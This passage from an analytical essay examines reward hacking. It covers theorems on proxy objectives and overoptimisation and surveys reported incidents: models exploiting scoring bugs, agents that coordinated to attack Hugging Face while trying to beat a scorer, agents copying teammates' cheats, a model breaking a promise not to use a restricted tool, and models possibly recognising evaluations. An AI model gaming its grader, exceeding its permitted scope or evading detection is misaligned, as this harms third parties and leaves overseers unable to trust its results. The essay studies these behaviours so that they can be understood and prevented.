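A designer might hope to find an incomplete proxy that never misleads, however hard the system optimises it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, show that this is almost impossible. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected total rewards of policy π under two reward functions, say the proxy and the true reward. The pair is hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

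J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Moving from π to π′ is an improvement according to one function and a deterioration according to the other. If no such policies exist, the pair of functions is unhackable.

In their example, a robot can clean three rooms, each worth one point to the owner. If the robot simply chooses which rooms to clean, a proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never gives a higher score to a choice that the owner considers worse. But a proxy that counts only the attic gives a higher score to cleaning the attic than to cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the other two cleaned.

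The main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that it includes every small variation on some policy. If two reward functions are unhackable on such a set, then either one of them gives every policy in the set the same value or both rank the policies identically. The set of all policies that choose each action with a fixed probability in each state meets this condition. The set of all policies that come close to the highest proxy reward also meets it, so the theorem still applies when bad policies are ignored.

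Randomised choices make the condition so strict. Suppose three suppliers are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to the manufacturer, and a proxy scores them 1, 0.8 and 0. The proxy ranks the suppliers correctly. Now suppose an agent places 65% of its orders with the best supplier and 35% with the worst. This policy is worth 0.65 by both measures, so the manufacturer prefers it to using the middle supplier, but the proxy scores the middle supplier higher. To avoid such reversals, the proxy must also get the relative distances between the suppliers right. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem places the same requirement on a utility function, which can vary only in its zero and its unit.

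However, if the set of policies is finite and at least two of them behave differently, there is a useful proxy that is unhackable even though it does not rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. A manufacturer that gives its agent a short list of purchasing plans could in principle use such a proxy, but it would have to know a good deal about its own preferences to recognise it.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward function for a narrow task will be hackable with respect to people's broader values. This conclusion is a precise version of P1's consequences, but it covers only which policies exist, not how a system would get from a good policy to a bad one.

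### Why true reward can rise and then fall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically how this happens. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting less. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of these coordinates, so every reward function corresponds to a direction in which reward rises fastest. In a finite environment, the points for all possible policies fill a solid shape with flat faces.

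Training tends to move the policy roughly in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If that direction is less than 90° from the one that raises the true reward fastest, both rewards rise while the policy moves through the inside of the shape. When the policy reaches a face, it can't go straight on, so it follows the face in a direction that still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward.

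In a simplified example, a buyer has at most 10 hours a week and spends x of them haggling over prices and y chasing late deliveries. The proxy is 2x + y and the true reward is x + 2y.

| Haggling x | Chasing deliveries y | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 4 | 16 | 14 |
| 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

While the buyer has spare time, adding two hours of haggling for every hour spent on deliveries raises the proxy fastest, and true reward rises too. The spare time runs out at (6, 4). After that, the buyer can raise the proxy only by taking hours from deliveries, and true reward falls.

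Karwowski and colleagues use this picture to derive a rule for stopping in time. The designer needs an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Let η(i) be the point for the policy at step i, and R₁ the proxy's vector of weights, restricted to the directions in which policies can move. Training should stop at the first step where

[J₁(π(i+1)) − J₁(π(i))] / ‖η(i+1) − η(i)‖ < sin θ · ‖R₁‖

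The left side is the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance. In the example, the angle θ is 36.9°, so sin θ is 0.6. ‖R₁‖ is √5 ≈ 2.24, so the threshold is 1.34. The first stretch gains 2.24 per unit of distance, but the second gains only 0.71, which is below the threshold, so the buyer stops at (6, 4).

The rule guarantees that true reward never falls during training, for any true reward within the angle θ of the proxy. If gains per unit of distance shrink as training goes on, the stopping point also has the best worst case. Otherwise, training may stop at a worse point than necessary, but still before true reward falls. Because the rule is designed for the worst case, it can stop training while true reward is still rising. If the proxy in the example had been exactly right, stopping at (6, 4) would have given up 4 of the 20 available points. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, early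 stopping always prevented a decline but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The designer also has to know θ. If the real angle is larger than the designer assumed, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule.

### Scaling laws for overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, looked for the same rise and fall in language models. Measuring it would have required a very large number of human judgements, so they used a "gold-standard" reward model instead. The gold model labelled pairs of outputs, and they trained proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised against the proxies, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n, and used the gold model to check whether the outputs had really improved.

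For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold reward followed a simple curve:

R(d) = d · (α − β log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π₀)

The constants α and β depend on the size of the proxy model and the amount of data it was trained on. The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance. Since the divergence is the square of d, the gain reaches zero at about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak. Beyond that, the model is worse than it was before training.

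Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the curve also fits methods that train directly on preference data, without a separate reward model, so removing the explicit score doesn't remove the problem. They used GPT-4's judgements as the standard, so neither study measured a decline in quality as judged by people.

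Gao and colleagues found no equally clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The designer has M comparisons between pairs of responses and allows a divergence of at most K. Only a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. The expected gain in true reward is then at most

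σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

They also prove that some sets of comparisons achieve this up to a constant factor. The formula accounts for the initial √K growth in the earlier studies and shows where that growth must end. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), the comparisons contain too little information for further optimisation to help. More data raises this ceiling very slowly. With p = 1, going from 300 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 44%.

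The formula describes a plateau, while the earlier curve falls after its peak. In the proof, the proxy for each response is its expected true reward given the comparisons. A policy's expected proxy reward then equals its expected true reward, so a larger budget K cannot make the best policy worse. Like the correction with Bayes' rule, this proxy discounts high scores that rest on weak evidence. A decline requires a proxy that doesn't do this, and reward models trained in the usual way aren't guaranteed to do it.

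To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold reward each could achieve with best-of-n, for n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve proportional to √log M plus a constant explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, and fit slightly better than √log M when the labels were noisy. The experiments therefore show that returns to data diminish very quickly, but they don't firmly establish the square root. They involved no human judges and no further training of the language model, and the theory assumes light-tailed rewards.

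### How much information a safe objective needs

Those scaling laws concern lost improvements. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use a similar argument about information to study when a proxy leads to disaster. In their model, an outcome is a complete course of events, and the true reward r* gives each outcome a number between −1 and 1. The designer first fixes a proxy reward r̂. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Both rewards are "consequentialist", meaning that they depend only on the outcome and not on the actions that led to it.

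Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two reference points. V₀ is the best expected true reward of a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's preferences. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network, for example, will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. V̄ is the best expected true reward from competently maximising a reward function unrelated to the designer's preferences, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of that result. They expect V̄ to be far lower than V₀, because a very capable agent would rearrange the world for an arbitrary purpose. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀.

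This definition does not treat every loss as a catastrophe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, make the same distinction with a different baseline, the value of not deploying the agent. A robot that knocks over a vase does worse than that baseline, but it does not come close to undoing the benefits of past human activity.

The main theorem makes two further assumptions. The true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, so learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other. The true rewards are also independent of what the agent is able to bring about. If the agent's expected true reward is nevertheless at least V†, the proxy must satisfy

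I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

Here I(r*; r̂) is the number of bits of information the proxy contains about the true reward. Each outcome has a probability, averaged over environments, that a capable agent could produce it if it tried, and the attainability p is the highest of these probabilities. D(a ‖ b) is a·log₂(a/b) + (1−a)·log₂((1−a)/(1−b)), which becomes large as b approaches zero.

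The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to produce. The proxy therefore has to identify enough safe outcomes that at least one is likely to be attainable. This takes about 1/p outcomes, where p is the probability that any given one is attainable. If the proxy contains less information than the bound requires, a fully capable agent that maximises the proxy will perform catastrophically in expectation.

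Whether the requirement is prohibitive depends on the numbers. Suppose V† is 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01, and the most attainable outcome is possible in only one in a billion environments. Then D is 2.3 bits and the bound is 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, which is not much data by current standards. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure because they suppose that specifying a single safe outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer would need millions or billions of such outcomes.

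The result depends mostly on the assumption that outcomes give no information about each other. People state preferences that cover a vast number of outcomes at once, such as that the power should stay on, rather than listing complete histories of the world. A second theorem allows for this by sorting outcomes into known groups with equal rewards, and p becomes the attainability of a whole group. Marklund and colleagues argue that p would still be tiny, but this follows only if the outcomes in a group tend to be attainable or unattainable together. A capable agent can nearly always find some way to keep the power on, so p would be close to 1 for that group, and the bound in the numerical example would shrink to about 2 bits.

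But the outcomes in such a broad group don't all have equal rewards, since an agent could do something terrible to keep the power on. Real preferences lie somewhere between independent outcomes and a few simple groups, and the theorems don't establish where. The result also applies only when nobody revises the objective and the agent maximises it without limits. Marklund and colleagues prove that with weaker optimisation, even a proxy with very little information can beat V₀, if some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others.

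### Whether training finds the bad policies

Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy and the true reward disagree about some pair of policies, but training may never reach that pair. They acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also counts harmless disagreements. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes won't solve climate change, so it doesn't matter that its proxy would undervalue doing so.

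*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a definition that leaves out such cases. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy, and the proxy is hackable if this happens with an optimal policy for it. This definition is closer to what P3 needs, though training may not reach an optimal policy either.

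The chance that best-of-n finds a bad output depends on how common such outputs are and on the number of samples, n. Suppose one output in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the scorer and gets the highest possible score. Best-of-10 finds one about 0.1% of the time, best-of-1,000 about 10% of the time, and best-of-100,000 almost always. Increasing n can therefore turn a flaw that almost never affects the result into one that usually determines it, without any change to the scorer or the model.

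Experiments show that optimising an imperfect proxy does not always produce a bad policy, but does so often enough to be a practical concern. Karwowski and colleagues trained agents in thousands of small artificial environments with randomly generated true and proxy rewards. In 19.3% of the experiments, true reward rose at first and then fell. That figure includes very small declines, and random rewards are unlike the ones designers write. Skalse and colleagues cite another study in which researchers built flawed proxies by hand, and 5 of the 9 settings led to reward hacking.

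Whether selection does harm depends on the kind of error. Wahi gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Every score is off by the same amount, so the ranking is still correct and no amount of selection does harm. The uniform-error bound from the previous section also limits the loss whenever the proxy is nearly right everywhere. P3 therefore holds for proxies whose errors vary between options and are large for some options the system can reach.

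P2 is true of best-of-n because the method only selects for a high score. Reinforcement learning is less reliable and often settles on a policy far from optimal. This can protect a principal from a bad proxy, but the protection may disappear when the training method improves. Skalse and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which the proxy and true reward rose together until true reward suddenly collapsed. A developer who saw no hacking with a weaker method therefore has little assurance about a stronger one.

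P2 is also less certain once training ends. Marklund and colleagues note that developers often stop training early and then deploy the system with fixed parameters. The system then no longer explicitly maximises its training reward, and it may or may not behave as if it did.

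## What current AI systems do with the scores they are given

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game that awards points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress round the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) reports that the agent scored 20% higher than human players on average, even though it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way.

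The boat-racing agent had no information about races except the score. Current language models have learned from text what people usually want, yet some still cheat. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a post by an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, describes models from several developers that exploited bugs in scoring code to get impossibly high scores. The models showed awareness that users didn't want this, and they disavowed such strategies when METR asked about them. So ignorance of the principal's wishes doesn't explain these cases, though it does explain the boat's behaviour.

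### Cheating in tests of ability

METR measures a model's ability by its "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the result depended heavily on how it scored attempts that involved cheating. METR's standard method counts them as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours).

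METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

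METR, the principal here, wants to know how long a task the model can really do, and it uses the pass mark on each task as a proxy. If every pass mark is accepted, the estimate is more than 20 times as high as the one from METR's standard method. This factor doesn't measure how often the model cheated, because a few long tasks have a large effect on the estimate. Discarding the suspect attempts left no data for several of those tasks, which implies that METR had found cheating in every attempt at them.

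METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It believes the instructions and exact wording of tasks affect how often a model cheats, so another test could have produced a different rate. OpenAI had the right to approve the post before publication, though METR says it did not change any of its own conclusions as a result.

### What the Hugging Face agents were after

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated on OpenAI's premises. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from each other began to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700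 of these agents joined the attack. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched in these experiments took no part.

METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal answer keys. Many of them had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they were looking for a general way to get a passing score anyway.

Two details complicate the idea that each agent was simply maximising its score. The agents thought the scorer would check whether they had reached their answers legitimately, and they worked hard to defeat this check, which OpenAI had never implemented as far as METR knows. So they were pursuing their own, partly mistaken, idea of the score. Some agents also risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to gather information for the others, which makes little sense for an agent that cares only about its own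 result.

These conclusions about motive are less certain than the numbers, because the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. METR describes these agents as often unreliable.

In the Korea Times article *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier*, the economist Daron Acemoglu quotes one agent's reasoning. The agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reasons for continuing.

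### How cheating spreads between agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied both of those reasons in 17 preregistered experiments, with the design and predictions fixed before each one began. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed that test. The instructions forbade agents to bypass the tests or write special code for particular test inputs, and told them to write "ABORT" and explain why if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could fail the test or report it. Agents cheated by deliberately writing code that produced the wrong answer.

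In the team experiments, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' earlier submissions, usually with a label that marked each one as accepted or rejected. Most of the 20,111 agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. These are some of its results:

| What the agent had besides the task | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| An empty team record | 6% |
| A sentence stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
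| A record with a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A record with an accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A record with a cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The third row is the most relevant to the argument about stated objectives. The agents in that experiment had no example to copy and still had the rule against cheating. Adding only a description of how the scoring worked made cheating about seven times as common.

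Vaid considers two explanations for why agents copy a cheat. The first is that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission. When they saw identical code, they copied it far more often with an "accepted" label than with a "rejected" label or none. The second is that the cheat shows agents how to pass a test that every correct solution fails, which would explain why most agents copied even a cheat with a "rejected" label. Both explanations are probably partly true. Vaid also looked for a sign of permission in the internal activity of a small open model, on a scale where 0 meant working alone and 1 meant being told that cheating was allowed. Agents scored 0.49 when they saw an accepted cheat and 0.35 when they saw the same cheat without labels, but the confidence intervals overlap.

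The effect depended heavily on the model. When the record contained one accepted cheat, gpt-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, and gpt-5.6-terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5, made by Anthropic, never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. With one planted cheater and no labels, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds on the first problem. Warnings from honest agents kept it at 12%. But on the next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation 70% of the time if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes,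 the rates were 39% and 32%, so the tendency seems to come mostly from what the agent has just read.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the rates don't apply to ordinary work. The differences between conditions are more informative, because the share of agents that cheated ranged from 6% to 94% although the model's parameters never changed. The model neither always maximised its score, which would have meant cheating whenever it could, nor always followed its instructions, which would have meant never cheating.

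### Reward as a training signal

P2 claims only that training selects behaviour for a high score. It is tempting to go further and assume that the trained system has the score as its goal. Alex Turner, an AI researcher, argued against this assumption in 2022, and the mathematics of reinforcement learning shows why it can fail. In a simple version, a model in situation s takes action a and receives reward R. The training algorithm then changes the model's parameters θ by

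Δθ = α · R · ∇ log π(a | s)

The last factor is the direction in parameter space that makes action a more likely in situation s, and α is a small step size. The reward R only determines how far the parameters move in that direction. The formula doesn't require the model to observe R or represent it internally. Reward reinforces whatever produced the action, which could be a pursuit of reward, a wish to help or a habit.

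*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known example of a habit. An agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right end of the level during training, and it learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

Something similar could happen to the purchasing agent. If Birch gave the lowest quote on every training order, "buy from Birch" and "buy at the lowest price" would earn the same reward, and the agent could learn either rule. Suppose it learned to buy from Birch. When Corran then offered its cheap and unreliable parts, the agent would ignore the offer, and the manufacturer would, by luck, be better off than with an agent that had learned the stated objective. But the agent would also keep buying from Birch after a port strike or a steep price rise.

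Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, call the belief that training produces a model that satisfies its objective the "Objective Satisfaction Assumption". They state it in terms of a loss L, a number that training tries to make small, averaged over the situations the model will really meet. Let f̂ be the trained model and f* the best possible function. The assumption is that f̂ does as well as f*. The gap between them has three parts:

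L(f̂) − L(f*) = [L(f̂) − L(f₁)] + [L(f₁) − L(f₂)] + [L(f₂) − L(f*)]

Among all the models the designer's architecture allows, f₁ has the lowest loss on the training data and f₂ has the lowest loss in real use.

- The first bracket is the optimisation error, which arises because training stops before it finds f₁.
- The second is the estimation error, which arises because the training data differ from the real world. For example, a model may learn to recognise insects by the leaves behind them.
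- The third is the approximation error, which arises because no model of the chosen size and design can match f*.

Maier and colleagues argue that all three errors are above zero in practice, so the assumption is almost certainly false. The conclusion is right, but it establishes little by itself, because even a model that falls slightly short of its objective violates the assumption. The claim about the errors also needs correcting, because the optimisation error can be negative. A model whose training is stopped early sometimes does better in real use than the one that fits the training data best, so optimising the training score further can make a model worse even by its stated objective.

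Maier and colleagues also argue that developers need, in principle, a limit on optimisation, because nobody can tell in advance when more of it will become harmful. They consider it plausible that strong optimisation makes things worse by default. The existence of errors doesn't establish this, because the outcome depends on how the errors are distributed, as the results on heavy and light tails showed.

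### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

Turner's argument does not establish what any particular model has learned. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tests this directly. The paper calls a model "reward-seeking" to the extent that it represents its grader (the process that scores its outputs) and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, because a model may habitually skip difficult tests without any idea of a grader, and a reward-seeking model may behave perfectly as long as the grader rewards good behaviour.

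Because of this last possibility, watching a model's behaviour is usually not enough. Højmark and colleagues therefore change what the model believes. They make two copies of it and train each on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. For one copy, the documents describe a grader that rewards some feature f and a developer who prefers the opposite. For the other copy, the roles are reversed. The measure is

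grader gap = (rate of f when the grader rewards f) − (rate of f when the grader rewards the opposite)

A model that follows the developer would have a negative gap, and a model that follows the grader would have a positive one.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that targeted only capabilities, with no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. An earlier version broke its promise 40% of the time if the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 24% of the time if they described one that rewards honesty. For a version from late in training, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

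The gap also grew on average across 14 coding evaluations in which the choice was only about style, though the strength of the trend varied. Gaps between other authorities, such as users and the developer, changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that training simply made the model more responsive to everyone's wishes.

In one transcript, which Højmark and colleagues picked as a striking case, a user asked a model for a random odd number. A stray block of data indicated that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered "4".

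These results count against a strong reading of Turner's argument, in which reward never becomes anything like a goal. They come from one training run and from versions of the model that had not yet had safety training, so they don't describe the products people use. But they support the worry behind P2, because more training on scores made the model more likely to do what the grader would reward, even against the wishes of the people it was supposed to serve.

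### A model trained on flawed environments

After the Hugging Face incident, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic studied what happens to a model when much of its training rewards cheating. The blog Astral Codex Ten described their work in August 2026. They trained a version of Claude, which they named "Hacker Opus", on the worst training environments they could find, in which tasks were badly constructed or impossible. Hacker Opus also hacked in a simulation of the conditions that had led OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, and it cheated on many other tests.

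But on tasks that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, it behaved no worse than the regular model. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot, and it refused to escape to the open internet when someone encouraged it to. Qi and colleagues could get it to do such things only by telling it in an added prompt that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible.

Earlier work makes this surprising. In 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to give dangerous advice on unrelated subjects. A 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues is closer to Qi's because it involved reward hacking in real coding environments. According to a summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the study found strong misbehaviour in every evaluation, including sabotage. One remedy that worked was "inoculation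 prompting", in which developers tell the model during training that the hack is acceptable. The reward stays the same but the model learns something different from it, which fits Turner's argument.

Astral Codex Ten also reports two explanations of why cheating might stay within graded tasks. Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer, distinguishes reflexes, such as a clickbait style, from plans with many steps. On this account, reflexes carry over from training to everyday use because the model acts on them without thinking first, while plans to cheat don't carry over because they make sense only where there is a score to gain. This is a hypothesis based largely on everyday experience with two models, and others still have to test it. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, distinguishes automatic graders, which a model can hack, from graders with looser standards, which it can only flatter.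 He suspects that models place human users in the second group.

If Qi's finding holds up, it is good news for someone who asks a model for advice, because the model sees no score, but it is less reassuring for a manufacturer whose purchasing agent works under a savings target. An agent with an explicit target is in much the same position as a model that sees a grader, and Hacker Opus misbehaved when it saw one.

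### Large differences between models

All the leading developers train their models heavily on scores. If optimisation by itself caused reward hacking, their models should all do it at fairly similar rates. In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security company, published a comparison that suggests otherwise. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, an article based on reporting by TechCrunch, gives these reward-hacking rates over 25 scenarios:

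| Model | Developer | Reward-hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The top seven models were all from OpenAI and Anthropic. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. One failure in 25 scenarios would be 4%, so the lowest figure, 0.8%, must come from repeated runs or partial scores. The gap between 0.8% and 4.1% may not mean much, but the one between 4.1% and 62.8% is too large to dismiss as noise.

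So optimisation can't be the whole explanation. What developers reward, how carefully they check their training tasks and what other training they add probably matter a great deal. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit AI research group EleutherAI, supports this. The researchers tried to produce reward hacking through reinforcement learning, but couldn't get high rates in any training run they had the resources to study. Many of the apparent hacks they saw were genuine but faulty attempts at the task that passed because the tests were incomplete.

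But the comparison doesn't show that optimisation is harmless, because it covers finished products that differ in many ways at once. Experiments that change only the training are better at isolating its effect. Højmark and colleagues examined a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. Its average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The same kind of training had a much smaller effect on another model, Kimi K2.5. Together with the o3 results, this suggests that the danger comes from optimising a score that rewards cheating, and that the size of the effect depends on the model.

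A model may also get a low rate on Gray Swan's tracker because it recognises a test for cheating and expects the test to reward honesty. It would then be behaving honestly while still pursuing a score. Højmark and colleagues saw this in one of their simpler tests, where a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor.

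METR raised the same concern in June, when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated openly. METR found this somewhat reassuring because it meant OpenAI could detect bad behaviour. It wrote that it might become more worried if later models showed far less bad behaviour, since they could have learned to avoid detection. Less than six months later, another OpenAI model had the lowest rate in Gray Swan's comparison. Better training could explain the change just as well as learning to avoid detection. The two organisations used different tests, and their published rates aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

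Rankings also depend on the test. Vaid cites a 2026 study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5. Vaid found the opposite with newer models from the same two companies. Fakti, a Bulgarian news site, similarly points out that two Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, were the best in Gray Swan's other results at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, although the older Gemini 3.8 Flash did very badly on reward hacking.

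### Acemoglu's diagnosis

In October 2026, Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, argued that the recent incidents show a "distorted intelligence", not that models have become too advanced to control. He blamed relentless training on imperfect measures such as user approval, engagement, task completion and benchmark results. He compared such a model to a car with an impressive engine and broken steering. Training for each new measure changes the whole model, and he suspects that each round may distort its performance elsewhere in ways that nobody can foresee, though he admits that it is impossible to know this for sure.

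The first part of this diagnosis fits the evidence well. GPT-5.6 Sol, the agents in Vaid's experiments and Hacker Opus all cheated on measures of task completion. The claim that the distortion spreads through the whole model is harder to support. MacDiarmid's results suggest that it does, but Hacker Opus behaved normally when no grader was visible.

Acemoglu recommends simpler measures that are harder to game, and applications that each do one narrow job with carefully calibrated measures. A simpler measure, such as a single pass mark, may leave out more of what the principal wants. A narrow job reduces the number of things that an objective can get wrong, but it doesn't prevent cheating. Vaid's agents cheated even though they had only one short programming problem to solve. The models with the lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's comparison are general-purpose ones, so a general model can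 also have a low rate of cheating, at least in tests.

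## What changes when other agents respond

According to P4, other agents' responses to a system make the faults of its stated objective worse, as Ashby's price cut did for the purchasing agent. But a system can also do badly among other agents when its objective is exactly right, because it wrongly predicts what they will do. Such failures come from false beliefs, so they don't count against stated objectives in particular. To tell the two kinds of failure apart, we can correct only the objective, then only the system's beliefs about others, and see which correction prevents the failure.

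### How a game can enlarge a small error

Suppose two manufacturers share a store of spare parts, and each has a software agent that decides whether to replace the parts it takes. An agent that replaces them cooperates, and one that doesn't defects. The true payoffs are as follows, with the row agent's payoff first:

| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 2.9 |
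| **Agent defects** | 2.9, 0 | 1, 1 |

Mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that defected alone would get 2.9 instead of 3. Mutual defection is one too, because an agent that cooperated alone would get 0 instead of 1.

Now suppose the designers of one agent enter 3.1 where they should have entered 2.9. This agent now scores higher by defecting whatever the other does, getting 3.1 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if it defects. The other agent has the correct payoffs and knows about the error, so it defects as well, since 1 is better than 0. An error of 0.2 in one agent's payoffs therefore leaves both manufacturers with 1 instead of 3.

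If the other agent had kept cooperating, the first manufacturer would have lost only 0.1 from the error. The uniform-error bound limits a lone decision-maker's loss to 0.4. The game doesn't violate that bound, because defecting is the best plan once the other agent defects. The whole loss comes from the change in the other agent's behaviour.

The result depends on how much better it truly was to cooperate than to defect when the other agent cooperated. An error of 0.2 would change nothing if a lone defector truly got 2, but an error of 0.002 would be enough to lower each side's payoff by 2 if a lone defector truly got 2.999. There is therefore no general limit on how much a game can multiply an error. For the loss to occur, the other agent also has to know about the error or learn of it from experience. Correct objectives don't guarantee the good outcome, because mutual defection is an equilibrium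 with or without the error, which removes only the better equilibrium of mutual cooperation.

Weaker optimisation would also have helped. The mistaken agent gains only 0.1 by its own score when it abandons cooperation. An agent that changed its behaviour only for a gain of at least 0.2 would have kept cooperating, and each manufacturer would still have 3.

### What a small error leaves intact

A game doesn't always enlarge the loss in this way. Suppose each stated payoff is within ε of the true one, and the agent plays cautiously, choosing the strategy that guarantees the highest stated payoff whatever the others do. Let v be the highest true payoff it could have guaranteed. The agent's true payoff is at least v − 2ε, by the same reasoning as for the uniform-error bound.

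In the example, v is 1, which is what the manufacturer received. The other 2 units were a gain from cooperation, and no strategy could have guaranteed them. Small errors are therefore most dangerous where much of the benefit depends on other agents' willingness to cooperate. A two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, has no gains from cooperation to lose.

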